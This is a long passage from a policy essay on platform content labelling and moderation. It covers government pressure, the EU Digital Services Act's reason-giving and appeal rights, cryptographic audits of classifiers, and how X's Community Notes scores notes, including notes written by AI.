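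The evidence of misuse so far is thin. The strongest example is Breton's August 2024 letter to Elon Musk, which warned of penalties if X did not curb illegal content. Breton sent it before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, and the Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. The Commission fined X about $140 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, not for its choices about what to leave up. One of the breaches concerned X's blue tick, which seemed to verify an account's identity although anyone could buy it. According to a press report that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites, the State Department itself looked for member states going beyond the act to censor online content and found no evidence of it.

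### Why coercion is hard to prove

Automated systems make it almost impossible for a plaintiff to establish what *Murthy* requires. In a hypothetical case, a platform demotes posts about vaccines when its classifier scores them above 0.9. Officials complain, and the company quietly lowers the threshold to 0.8. Over the next month it demotes 1,000 posts, of which 700 scored above 0.9 and would have been demoted anyway. Only the other 300 lost reach because of the change.

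The pressure caused 300 of the 1,000 demotions. An author who doesn't know her post's score can show only a 30 percent chance that hers was one of them. A court that asks whether officials *probably* caused the harm must therefore reject her claim and the other 999. If the company disclosed each post's score and the thresholds before and after the pressure, the 300 could easily prove their cases. When the company labels posts with a policy prompt, there may be no score to disclose, only an edited sentence in the prompt.

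The company's own account of why it changed the threshold may be unreliable, because it has an incentive to deny giving in to pressure from officials while they are in power, and to complain about that pressure once their opponents take over.

Government pressure to remove labels is even harder to prove in court, because it gives no author a grievance. It harms readers, who never see a warning and don't know there is anything to sue about.

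### What limits could work

Banning threats, as *Vullo* and the consent decree do, works best against explicit ones, because anyone can check the words. According to Techdirt, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said on a podcast that Disney could deal with the comedian Jimmy Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way", and Disney's network pulled his show within hours. A polite request from an office that decides on a company's merger can make refusing seem just as risky without containing a threat. A ban on threats also doesn't cover penalties that a legislature has written into law, such as the loss of immunity in India.

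A public log of official requests would help establish causation. Each entry could give the date, the agency, the post or claim at issue, and what the platform did. In the invented case, a log would have given the 300 authors a reason to ask what changed that month. It would work only if it also covered requests about rules and thresholds, because an official who wants a standard changed doesn't need to name a post. Palla and colleagues recommend that companies keep a record of prompt changes. Comparing that record with the log could show, for example, that a company edited its prompt two days after a call from a ministry. Some entries, such as those about criminal investigations, would have to be published late. Officials could also evade the log by telephoning, so companies would need a duty to record requests as well.

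The decree also contains a third limit, that officials may try to persuade platforms but not direct them. They can send platforms information that the companies are "free to use as they wish", such as a warning that a post gives the wrong date for an election. Whether a company really is free depends on who sends the information, so the rule would be stronger if the staff who sent it had no part in deciding penalties. It would be stronger still if officials replied publicly to posts under their own names, so that readers could see that the government disputes a claim and allow for its motives.

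These limits don't apply where the law lets officials impose the label, as it does in Singapore. In such places, an author depends on the right to challenge each decision.

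## Notice, appeal and outside inspection

Authors in the European Union have unusually strong rights to challenge a platform's decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms still do the labelling. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of moderation decisions enforced companies' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But the Act requires companies to explain those decisions, hear complaints and let outsiders inspect their systems.

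### The duty to give reasons

Under Article 17 of the act, a company that restricts a post must tell the author what it did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries. It must also state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which rule the post broke and how to appeal. The duty covers demotion, so it weakens the third premise, that outsiders can hardly check a labeller's decisions. An author who knows about a demotion can contest it, and a false reason leaves a record that a court can compare with other evidence.

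The duty to give reasons may not cover labels. Article 17 names removal, blocking and demotion as restrictions of visibility, and a label that doesn't change a post's reach may not count as one. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. Yet when Sekwenz (2026) searched the EU's public database of statements of reasons for synthetic media in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, she found only 1.42 million labels from all platforms since September 2023, against 129.8 million removals and 19.1 million demotions. She cautions that the database can't show how often platforms label, and TikTok may file its labels under another heading. But if companies treat plain labels as exempt, millions of authors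 have no right to know why their posts were labelled.

### Danny Mekić's hidden restriction

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist with more than 20,000 followers on X, found out about a restriction on his account only because other users told him. In a post on 11 October 2023, he had criticised an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software for finding posts associated with child sexual exploitation restricted his whole account because of that post.

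The ruling of the Court of Amsterdam (2024) sets out the effects. X stopped suggesting his name when users typed it, left his posts out of search results and kept them out of the feeds of people who didn't follow him. Critics call this *shadow banning*. The events unfolded as follows:

1. On 13 October another user reported that the account was missing from search, and Mekić wrote to X.
2. On 15 October X sent a standard acknowledgement that mentioned no restriction.
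3. On 24 October he went to court without a lawyer, using the EU's procedure for small cross-border claims.
4. On 12 January 2024 X's lawyers named the post, accepted that it had broken no rule and said X had lifted the restriction.

X argued that Mekić could still use the main functions, that its terms allowed it to change the service, and that it could not reasonably send such notices at its scale. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that reduced visibility is a restriction under Article 17 even when it affects a whole account. It also found that terms letting X withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason were unfair to consumers, and noted that the act places additional transparency duties on large platforms.

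Mekić won $1.87, about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription, and €162.43 in costs. The court also ordered X to give him a proper point of contact or pay €100 a day. It found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to issue a declaration saying so or to order a full statement of reasons. By then he knew why X had restricted him, and he had claimed no harm from the breach.

The right to reasons has a serious weakness. A company can restrict an account for a week and explain why only after the account holder sues, which leaves the court with little to order. A politician whose account X demoted in the last week of a campaign could win the same case but would not recover the visibility lost that week.

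Damages may be larger than $1.87, since Mekić asked only for a refund. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) mentions a Belgian decision that awarded a member of the European Parliament about €27,000 under data protection law for undisclosed restrictions by Meta.

Mekić also sought his data under data protection law, but X cited possible company secrets and gave him only about 10 percent of what it held on him. In April 2026, two and a half years after the restriction, an appeal court ordered X to give him full access or pay €4,000 a day, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The restriction looks like an honest error, but the main evidence for that is X's own account.

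Leerssen also points out that Mekić's restriction was relatively easy to prove, because anyone could type his name into the search box. If X had only ranked his posts lower in people's feeds, he would have had no such test. The right to reasons therefore works worst for the marks that are hardest to notice, unless regulators and researchers look for them.

### Complaints to the platform

Article 20 gives authors at least six months to complain to the platform for free and bars the platform from deciding complaints by automated means alone. A person must therefore take part when an author objects, which limits the first premise, that software can mark everything by the platform's standard. Reviewers usually can't reject a rule, so a complaint tests how well the company applies its standard, not whether the standard is fair.

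In the act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission. Those nearly 50 million reversals are strong evidence that complaints do some good. Human review is also possible at this scale. Users filed about 226,000 appeals a day across all platforms, and at two minutes each, fewer than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts could handle them.

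Most people don't appeal. The European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database* contains 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the latest 180 days. If appeals continued at their earlier average pace, they would total about 41 million in the same period, or roughly 1 percent of that number. The comparison is crude because online shops delist products in enormous numbers, but the gap is large.

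Errors that nobody appeals could easily outnumber corrections. If only 3 percent of unappealed decisions were wrong, a tenth of the reversal rate on appeal, about 113 million wrong decisions would stand every six months, compared with about 12 million reversals.

Some complaints also fail because users can't make their case. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems didn't let users add explanations or supporting evidence, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Someone in Ro Khanna's position could not have attached the original photograph. The Commission made Meta's proposed changes legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting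 illegal content*.

### Outside dispute bodies

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This further weakens the third premise, because someone outside the company looks at the actual post.

The best figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope, and made about 10,300 decisions. It disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it could review the content. The rate was 52 percent when the platform had removed content and 63 percent when it had left up content that a user had reported. Like the platforms' own reversal rates, these figures cover only decisions that people chose to dispute, so they don't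 show how often platforms are wrong overall.

The process often fails because platforms don't send the centre the content to review. For this reason, the centre found for the user by default in 72 percent of its decisions. For suspended accounts, platforms provided the material in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. Some companies told the centre that they couldn't find the content.

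Platforms don't have to follow the centre's decisions, but they must engage with them in good faith. Three civil-society groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases the centre reviewed, and all of those concerned posts that platforms had left up. The centre disagreed with the platforms in 68 percent of these cases but knew of only a handful in which the platform had acted on its decision.

A decision also takes 65 days on average. As with late notes on X, most of the sharing is over by then, so an author who wins gets the post back too late to reach most of its audience.

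The centre began accepting disputes about labels and demotions only in March 2026, so its decisions on misinformation are the closest evidence so far. It upheld all 12 misinformation removals it reviewed, and it disagreed with the platform in 31 percent of 310 cases about posts left up. Platforms may apply their misinformation rules fairly well, or the rules may be loose enough to support almost any decision. The centre's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because it mainly judges platforms by their own policies.

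### What the public database reveals

Platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's database, where anyone can search them. This makes unannounced changes in standards and government pressure easier to detect. For example, the database could show a jump in demotions the day after a minister's complaint.

In the latest 180 days, 367 platforms submitted about 21 million statements of reasons a day, and 43 percent of the statements report a fully automated decision. That percentage is weak evidence about social media. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* warns that a few marketplaces dominate the totals, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

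The database also records what platforms choose to report. The study *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the number of statements with the number of monthly users in the EU:

| Platform | Statements (millions) | Monthly users (millions) | Statements per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169.3 | 178.3 | 949 |
| Facebook | 184.1 | 262.5 | 701 |
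| YouTube | 51.9 | 479.4 | 108 |
| Snapchat | 2.5 | 97.2 | 25 |
| X | 0.2 | 64.8 | 3 |

Either Facebook restricts its users about 200 times as often as X does, or X leaves much of its moderation out of these statements. There is reason to suspect the second. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) cites research showing that X described its moderation in the statements as entirely manual, while its transparency reports acknowledged automated tools. X itself said that software restricted Mekić in October 2023.

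Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements about moderation decisions that eight platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. Platforms applied 99 percent of the decisions uniformly across the EU and its closest partner countries, so a mistaken decision usually hides a post in all of them. Platforms don't have to report the language of a post, so researchers can't check whether speakers of smaller languages face more errors.

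The reasons platforms give are often vague. They most often report the violation as "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is of no use to the author or to researchers. On 2 December 2026 the Commission met the largest platforms to discuss data quality and inconsistencies in their reporting, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

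### Audits and access for researchers

Besides assessing their own risks, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can examine thresholds and prompts that authors never see, so an audit could test the part of the third premise that individual complaints can't.

Auditors sometimes find against the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the company again refused to introduce site-wide age checks. The first finding didn't change the company's conduct, and only a regulator can compel it to act. Scott and Jahangir add that the audit reports don't establish whether users are safe.

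The act also gives qualified researchers access to public data from the largest platforms, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can get internal data too. With data on reach, they could compare similar accounts on opposite sides of politics, which outsiders could not do properly in Brazil.

Platforms have resisted giving researchers access to data. In October 2025 the European Commission found provisionally that Meta and TikTok gave researchers inadequate access to public data. That December it fined X for breaches that included barriers to researchers. The United States has since joined the challenge to that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. After researchers sued, a Berlin appeal court ordered X in February 2026 to provide data on the reach of posts about Hungary's election that April, Reuters' *German court orders X to grant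 data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reported.

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes two more Commission tools, which deal with misuse more directly. One lets employees of the largest platforms report harmful practices anonymously. An insider may be the only person who can show that a company acted on a motive. The other checks more than 790 sets of terms several times a day and highlights changes. It can detect when a company rewrites a published policy to fit a decision, as Twitter did when it deleted NPR's name, but not when a company edits a private policy prompt.

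### Voluntary principles and the Oversight Board

Most of the world has no law like the Digital Services Act and relies on companies' promises. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-society groups relaunched in 2021, ask companies to publish figures on their moderation, notify the people affected, offer appeals, and use automation only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy.

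EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (July 2026) urged companies to start by committing to these principles, and stressed transparency, cultural competence and appeals. According to leaked documents it cites, Meta's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. A tool with that error rate would fail any reasonable test of confidence. But the principle sets no numerical threshold, so a company can claim to meet it by citing a good average.

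In 2025, free-expression officials from the United Nations and from regional bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa said in a joint declaration, as quoted by EFF, that AI moderation "can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship" and that biased data may make expression more uniform. The declaration and the Santa Clara Principles bind no company and are useful mainly as standards for critics, courts and legislators to cite.

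Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 and funds it through a trust. The company must follow the board's ruling on an individual post unless that would break the law, but may reject its wider recommendations. By the end of 2021, users had sent the board more than a million appeals, and it had decided 20 cases.

Meta's Oversight Board has been more useful for criticising Meta's rules than for helping individual authors. In February 2024 it criticised the company's policy on manipulated videos and recommended labelling more of them instead of removing them. Meta introduced "Made with AI" labels that spring, and they soon appeared on real photographs. The Board's advice had moved Meta towards a milder measure, but the Board did not control how Meta's software applied the labels. Meta also does not have to consult the Board before changing its rules. When it dropped its American fact-checkers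 and loosened its rules in January 2025, the Board complained that it had acted hastily.

### Advance notice for news outlets

Nearly all these safeguards begin after the platform has acted. The European Media Freedom Act, whose rule on platforms has applied since August 2025, is an exception. A news outlet can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent and subject to recognised editorial standards. If the platform wants to suspend the outlet or restrict the visibility of its content for breaking the platform's terms, it must first send the outlet its reasons and give it 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis.

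Under such a rule, Facebook could not lawfully have blocked the Kansas Reflector's links under its own terms within hours of a critical column. The outlet would have had a chance to point out the mistake while readers still wanted the article. The rule therefore weakens the fourth premise by making it harder to suppress a timely story.

The rule has large gaps, however. Platforms can skip the delay when they act against illegal content or carry out their duties to reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. A company could try to classify a misleading article as such a risk. The platform also decides whether to accept an outlet's declaration, and a freelance journalist or an activist group may not qualify. The rule also gives outlets that do publish falsehoods an extra day to circulate them.

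### Sending the same items again and again

Outsiders can test some systems without the company's cooperation. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this every two weeks. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 topics and translated them into Chinese. The program asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each text and records refusals. It also submits the texts to OpenAI's moderation tool. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the results must come from the tested system or from chance.

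Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more material related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on mailed abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues offer these events as leads for investigation, since the timing can't establish what caused the refusals.

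This method reveals unannounced changes in the standard, which partly answers the first and third premises. It works best on models that anyone can query. A social network's private classifier also uses the author's history and the speed of posting, which a tester can't hold constant, and the classifier's most important output may be a demotion that outsiders can't see. A tester also finds only what the test items cover. If a company started suppressing reports about its own safety record, a tester using 421 general topics would probably miss it. A classifier may also pass calm encyclopaedia prose but flag an angry post on the same subject.

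### Checking a secret list without seeing it

Companies keep hash lists and classifiers secret partly because publishing them would help people evade detection. Cryptography can let outsiders verify some facts about a secret list without seeing its contents.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) examines systems that compare users' files with a hidden list of known child abuse images, even on encrypted services. Apple proposed one for its photo service in 2021 and later abandoned it. Critics feared that a government could have political images added to the list. The paper presents protocols for three checks on these systems.

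Independent groups inspect the entries on the list and certify a specific version of it. The keeper of the list computes a *commitment* to that version, a short string that reveals nothing about the list but that the keeper can't later match to a different one. To add a photograph of a protest, an official would then have to persuade or deceive those groups as well as the company.

The keeper of the list can prove that a given item is not on it. In a simplified version, the keeper sorts the fingerprints by number before committing to them. Suppose a news photograph has the fingerprint 500. The keeper shows that the entries in positions 7 and 8 are 410 and 620. Because the list is sorted and these positions are adjacent, 500 is not on it. A more advanced proof can show this without revealing the neighbouring entries. Either proof covers only that fingerprint, so a cropped copy of the photograph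 with a different fingerprint needs its own proof.

The system guarantees that users whose files it wrongly matched will eventually find out, even if the company would rather stay silent. One reason for the delay is that immediate notice of every match would warn real offenders. Such a guarantee would have helped Mekić, who relied on other users to tell him.

The first check depends on the groups being honest and agreeing on what belongs on the list. That is realistic for child abuse images but much less so for "misleading" posts, where a group's approval would itself be a contested opinion.

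### Proving that everyone faced the same classifier

A commitment can also bind a company to one classifier. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains the method with an insurance company that must show customers it still uses the model that passed an audit. For labels, it would work like this:

1. The platform publishes a commitment to its classifier and threshold in a public place, so that everyone sees the same string.
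2. When it marks a post, it also produces a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a calculation which shows that the committed classifier, given this post, returned this score, without revealing how the classifier works.
3. The author's software checks the proof against the published string. If the platform had used a stricter classifier on this author, the check would fail.

If every proof passes, everyone faced the same classifier, but that classifier could still be unfair. One trained to mark any criticism of the platform's owner would produce a valid proof for every critic. The same program could also treat people differently, for example by adding 0.2 to the score of accounts on a hidden list built into it.

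Fairness needs a separate proof, and *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes one in which users also commit to the queries they sent, so that the company can't alter its records before an audit. The company then proves that its model meets a chosen measure of fairness on those records. Somebody still has to choose the measure, and equal error rates for two groups don't show whether the model is fair to a group left out of the comparison.

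In the workflow that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* illustrates, the company sees the audit's test data before it commits to a model, so a dishonest company could build one that behaves well on those examples and badly on others.

Proofs for large models take a lot of computation, so a platform might produce them only for a random sample of posts. Suppose it secretly uses a different classifier on 1 percent of posts, and auditors demand proofs for 500 posts chosen at random after the platform has recorded its decisions. The auditors would have a 99.3 percent chance of catching at least one switch. If the platform switched classifiers for only 1 post in 100,000, perhaps to suppress a single story, that chance would fall to about 0.5 percent. Because random checks are likely to miss such targeted acts, affected authors need the right to demand a proof, and to use that right they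 must first know that the platform acted on their post.

### Whether reasons help evaders

A common objection to openness is that spammers and propagandists will study the explanations and adapt. Leerssen accepts that this could happen in theory but considers it a remote concern, because platforms now explain far too little. Article 17 also exempts high-volume deceptive commercial content, so most spammers have no right to an explanation.

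The objection that notices help evaders is strongest against exact scores. If a propagandist learns from a notice that a post scored 0.93 and the threshold is 0.90, they can reword it until it scores 0.89. A notice that names the rule and the offending passage reveals much less. Professional evaders can also discover demotions without any notice, by posting a hundred versions from a hundred accounts and seeing which ones spread. Secrecy therefore harms honest people more than evaders, because an ordinary author with one account can't run such tests.

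A company could tell authors at once what it did to their content, which rule it applied and which words triggered the decision, while sharing scores and thresholds only with auditors, vetted researchers and courts. A judge could then use the scores and thresholds to settle claims of government pressure without making them public, which would help people evade detection.

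## Sharing the power to label among many parties

Notices, appeals and audits are meant to hold the company accountable for its labelling decisions. Other safeguards take those decisions away from the company. With *bridging*, users write and rate the labels, and a label appears only when people who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. With *middleware*, each user picks an independent service to label or filter their feed.

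Bridging has been tried on a far larger scale. X's Community Notes uses it, and Meta and TikTok have adopted versions. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging eases the fear that whoever regulates speech will yield to a company or a government, because it leaves the discretion to the users as a group. Whether X's users have that discretion depends on how the software turns their ratings into a decision, and on who writes the notes.

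### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, Twitter picked out a note when 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful", but a coordinated group could exploit that rule. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the replacement they built at Twitter.

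The software tries to predict every rating. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "not helpful" as 0 and, since a later update, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The prediction is:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint score, f_u, by the note's, f_n. It raises the prediction when the two scores have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The software estimates the viewpoint scores from people's past ratings, without data on who is on the left or the right, and in practice the scores track political ideology closely.

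The software chooses all these numbers together so as to make this total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty for large helpfulness scores is five times the penalty for large viewpoint scores. A note's helpfulness score therefore mainly reflects the part of its good ratings that shared viewpoint can't explain. Wojcik and colleagues chose these penalties because they considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one.

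A note appears under the post if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40. The software classes it as not helpful if the score is −0.08 or below, and as "needs more ratings" if the score is in between. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the 0.40 cut-off was still in use in 2025, with the added condition that the note's viewpoint score must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

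In an invented example, the general average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and raters on the left have a viewpoint score of −1 and those on the right +1. Two notes each get ten ratings, all "helpful", so every rating is 0.7 above the average.

Ten left-wing raters approved the first note. Crediting the whole 0.7 to helpfulness would give a penalty of 0.15 × 0.7² = 0.074. Crediting one-sixth to helpfulness and five-sixths to viewpoint gives the lowest penalty, 0.012. The note's helpfulness is therefore 0.12, so X doesn't show the note.

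Five raters on the left and five on the right approved the second note. A viewpoint score that raised the predicted ratings from the left would lower those from the right by the same amount, so only helpfulness can explain the approval. The note's helpfulness score is 0.69, so X shows it.

The table adds two notes on which the right is divided.

| Left-wing raters who approved | Right-wing raters who approved | Helpfulness | Shown? |
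|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | No ratings | 0.12 | No |
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.69 | Yes |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.447 | Yes |
| 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.397 | No |

In the last row, 14 of 20 raters found the note helpful, but it still doesn't appear. This protects speakers, because a party can't put notes on its opponents' posts with its own members' votes alone. It also lets a determined minority block a note that most raters want.

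The software also determines whose ratings count. In the original design, it ran the calculation once, dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66 percent of the time, and ran it again. This filter and a similar test of note writers together removed about half of the raters.

Twitter tested the notes on representative samples of its users. In December 2021, notes chosen by the new method made people 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the 84 percent rule. In a second test, with 15,935 users in April 2022, notes chosen by the new method made people about 26 percent less likely to agree, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Twitter was testing its own product, and each test used a few dozen notes. The lack of a party gap is still notable because fact-checkers'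 labels work less well on people who distrust fact-checkers.

### Most notes never appear

Truong and colleagues report that only 8.3 percent of the notes volunteers proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 reached "helpful" status, and that these took an average of 26 hours to do so. A note that arrives that late barely reduces reposts. New volunteers also became less likely to stay active. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63 percent were still active six months later, compared with 44 percent of those who started in late 2024.

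DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing*, a newsletter on digital deception, that 88 percent of notes were still waiting for more ratings in October 2026, a share that had been fairly stable for three years. A note needs about ten ratings in practice, and 54 percent of the notes written in June 2026 that were still waiting had fewer, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme.

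Elon Musk announced in July 2026 that X would send people direct messages about posts that later receive a note, according to *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (Campbell, 2026). This is a partial remedy, because it would help readers who saw a post before its note appeared but not readers of posts that never receive one.

Ratings weren't the problem in the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. Posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. A spokesman told PolitiFact that the Associated Press's feed had loaded one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt. The two updates together gave him 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The Trump administration's chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false.

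DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the same claim about the election. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, many citing official results, but none of the 60 appeared on the posts. An outside dashboard classed nearly all of them as deadlocked rather than short of ratings.

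DiResta infers that partisan raters blocked the notes. She didn't publish the ratings by viewpoint, but by the arithmetic above, that could easily happen. She thinks the system works well on scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, where no political faction has a stake. On a claim that one side wants to believe, the system measures whether opponents can agree on a note, not whether the claim is true.

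### Campaigns to bury a note

Because the rule needs agreement, people can attack it by withholding agreement. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings. In a small trial where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the software hid only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes. In larger trials with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and ratings as sparse as they are on X, it hid more than 40 percent of the helpful notes under every condition they tried, before they added anyone acting in bad faith.

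The researchers then added raters who marked down any note they thought good enough to appear. When these saboteurs made up about 12 percent of all raters, the system showed only unhelpful notes. It normally filters out raters who disagree with its results, but the filter failed once there were enough saboteurs to change those results, because they no longer looked inaccurate. Raters who coordinate against notes with a particular slant could suppress those notes if they made up 5 to 20 percent of all raters.

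These are simulations, and nobody has shown such a collapse on X, but campaigns against notes do happen. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its claims as unhelpful. The note had been rated helpful about three hours after its author proposed it, and it lost that status after about a day. The magazine found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, since later ratings often change a note's score. Still, a typical human-written note gets only a few dozen ratings, so instead of 12 percent of raters, a campaign would need only a handful of people whose viewpoint scores make their approval necessary.

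### When software writes the notes

X has accepted notes written by AI since September 2025. Outsiders can connect a program that proposes notes, and human volunteers rate these notes like any others. Volunteers see on the rating form that AI wrote the note.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built such a writer at MIT and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence, then drafted, checked and submitted a note. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

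X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. That comparison is unfair to the AI, because X let AI writers work on a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes therefore got a median of 22 ratings, while the human notes got 51, and X's scoring pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

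Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. They first modelled each rating separately, on the scale from 0 to 1. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. They then recalculated the helpfulness scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, though the share of notes reaching the cut-off did not differ significantly. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

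*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American free-market think tank R Street Institute, covers all the AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes, the reverse of what Li and Bakker found. The institute compared notes on different posts, so the AI notes may have done better partly because they were on easier posts. AI notes took about as long as human notes to reach a verdict, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours.

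In February 2026 X began letting Grok, its AI model, draft *collaborative notes*. An experienced volunteer flags a post, Grok writes a draft, and volunteers rate it and suggest changes, which Grok may adopt in a new version. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions produced up to 5 May.

Volunteers' influence depended heavily on the kind of feedback they gave. Later versions included 38 percent of criticisms of sources and 31 percent of editorial corrections, but only 4 percent of objections to using AI at all and 1 percent of value judgements. The best and final versions scored higher than the first drafts, so the feedback improved the notes. But X showed only 1.8 percent of the collaborative notes, compared with 14.1 percent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 percent of those written by people alone.

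De and colleagues blame a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note got ratings from 5 people, and only 41 percent of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The volunteers were also more partisan and more active than usual. But the feature clearly extends coverage, since 76.5 percent of the posts that got a collaborative note had no other proposed note.

### Who writes most of X's notes

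Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI, the company behind X, report that a single AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes shown broadly on X between 2 and 29 June 2026. It wrote 41 percent of the notes proposed but received only 22 percent of volunteers' ratings. They describe it as the largest user of the public connection for AI writers.

DiResta reported that six accounts run by X wrote over 90 percent of all AI notes in September 2026 and 55 percent of all the notes that X showed. X created Community Notes so that it would no longer decide what was misinformation, but DiResta thinks the company has now taken back much of that power.

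The Community Writer works in stages:

1. It collects posts that users have asked X to check, or have asked Grok about.
2. A model predicts which of these posts will end up with a note that raters approve, and discards the rest. It kept 17 percent of posts from the largest feed.
3. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. One has had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
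4. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval.
5. After submission, a model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

In June this process turned about 240,000 drafts into about 3,600 notes that readers saw. Human raters had to approve each note. Miller and colleagues argue that people therefore keep the final authority, and they are right that X's software can't put a note on a post by itself.

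But choosing which notes to propose is also a form of power. In the largest feed, the second stage discarded about a quarter of the posts on which a human-written note later succeeded. A model that learns to predict agreement will probably also avoid subjects on which people disagree, even if nobody at X intends this. If readers take a missing note as a sign that a post is sound, those omissions affect what they believe.

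A hypothetical example shows the effect a deliberate slant could have. Suppose that X shows 100 notes a week on each of two parties' false posts, and that the Community Writer writes 52 of each 100. X then tells it to stop writing notes on one party's posts. If other writers replace a third of the missing notes, that party's false posts get 65 notes a week, while the other party's get 100. Raters on both sides have approved every note, so no individual note would reveal the slant.

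Other writers might not replace even a third. In June, no human had proposed a note on 42 percent of the posts that had a helpful one. Outside AI writers are few. Of the 65 accounts that began X's entry test, 19 were still active. DiResta adds that X's engineers can use Grok and X's data for free, while outsiders must pay. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes running an outside AI writer. Many government websites block automated visitors, so her program often had to wait for a journalist to publish what an election official had already said.

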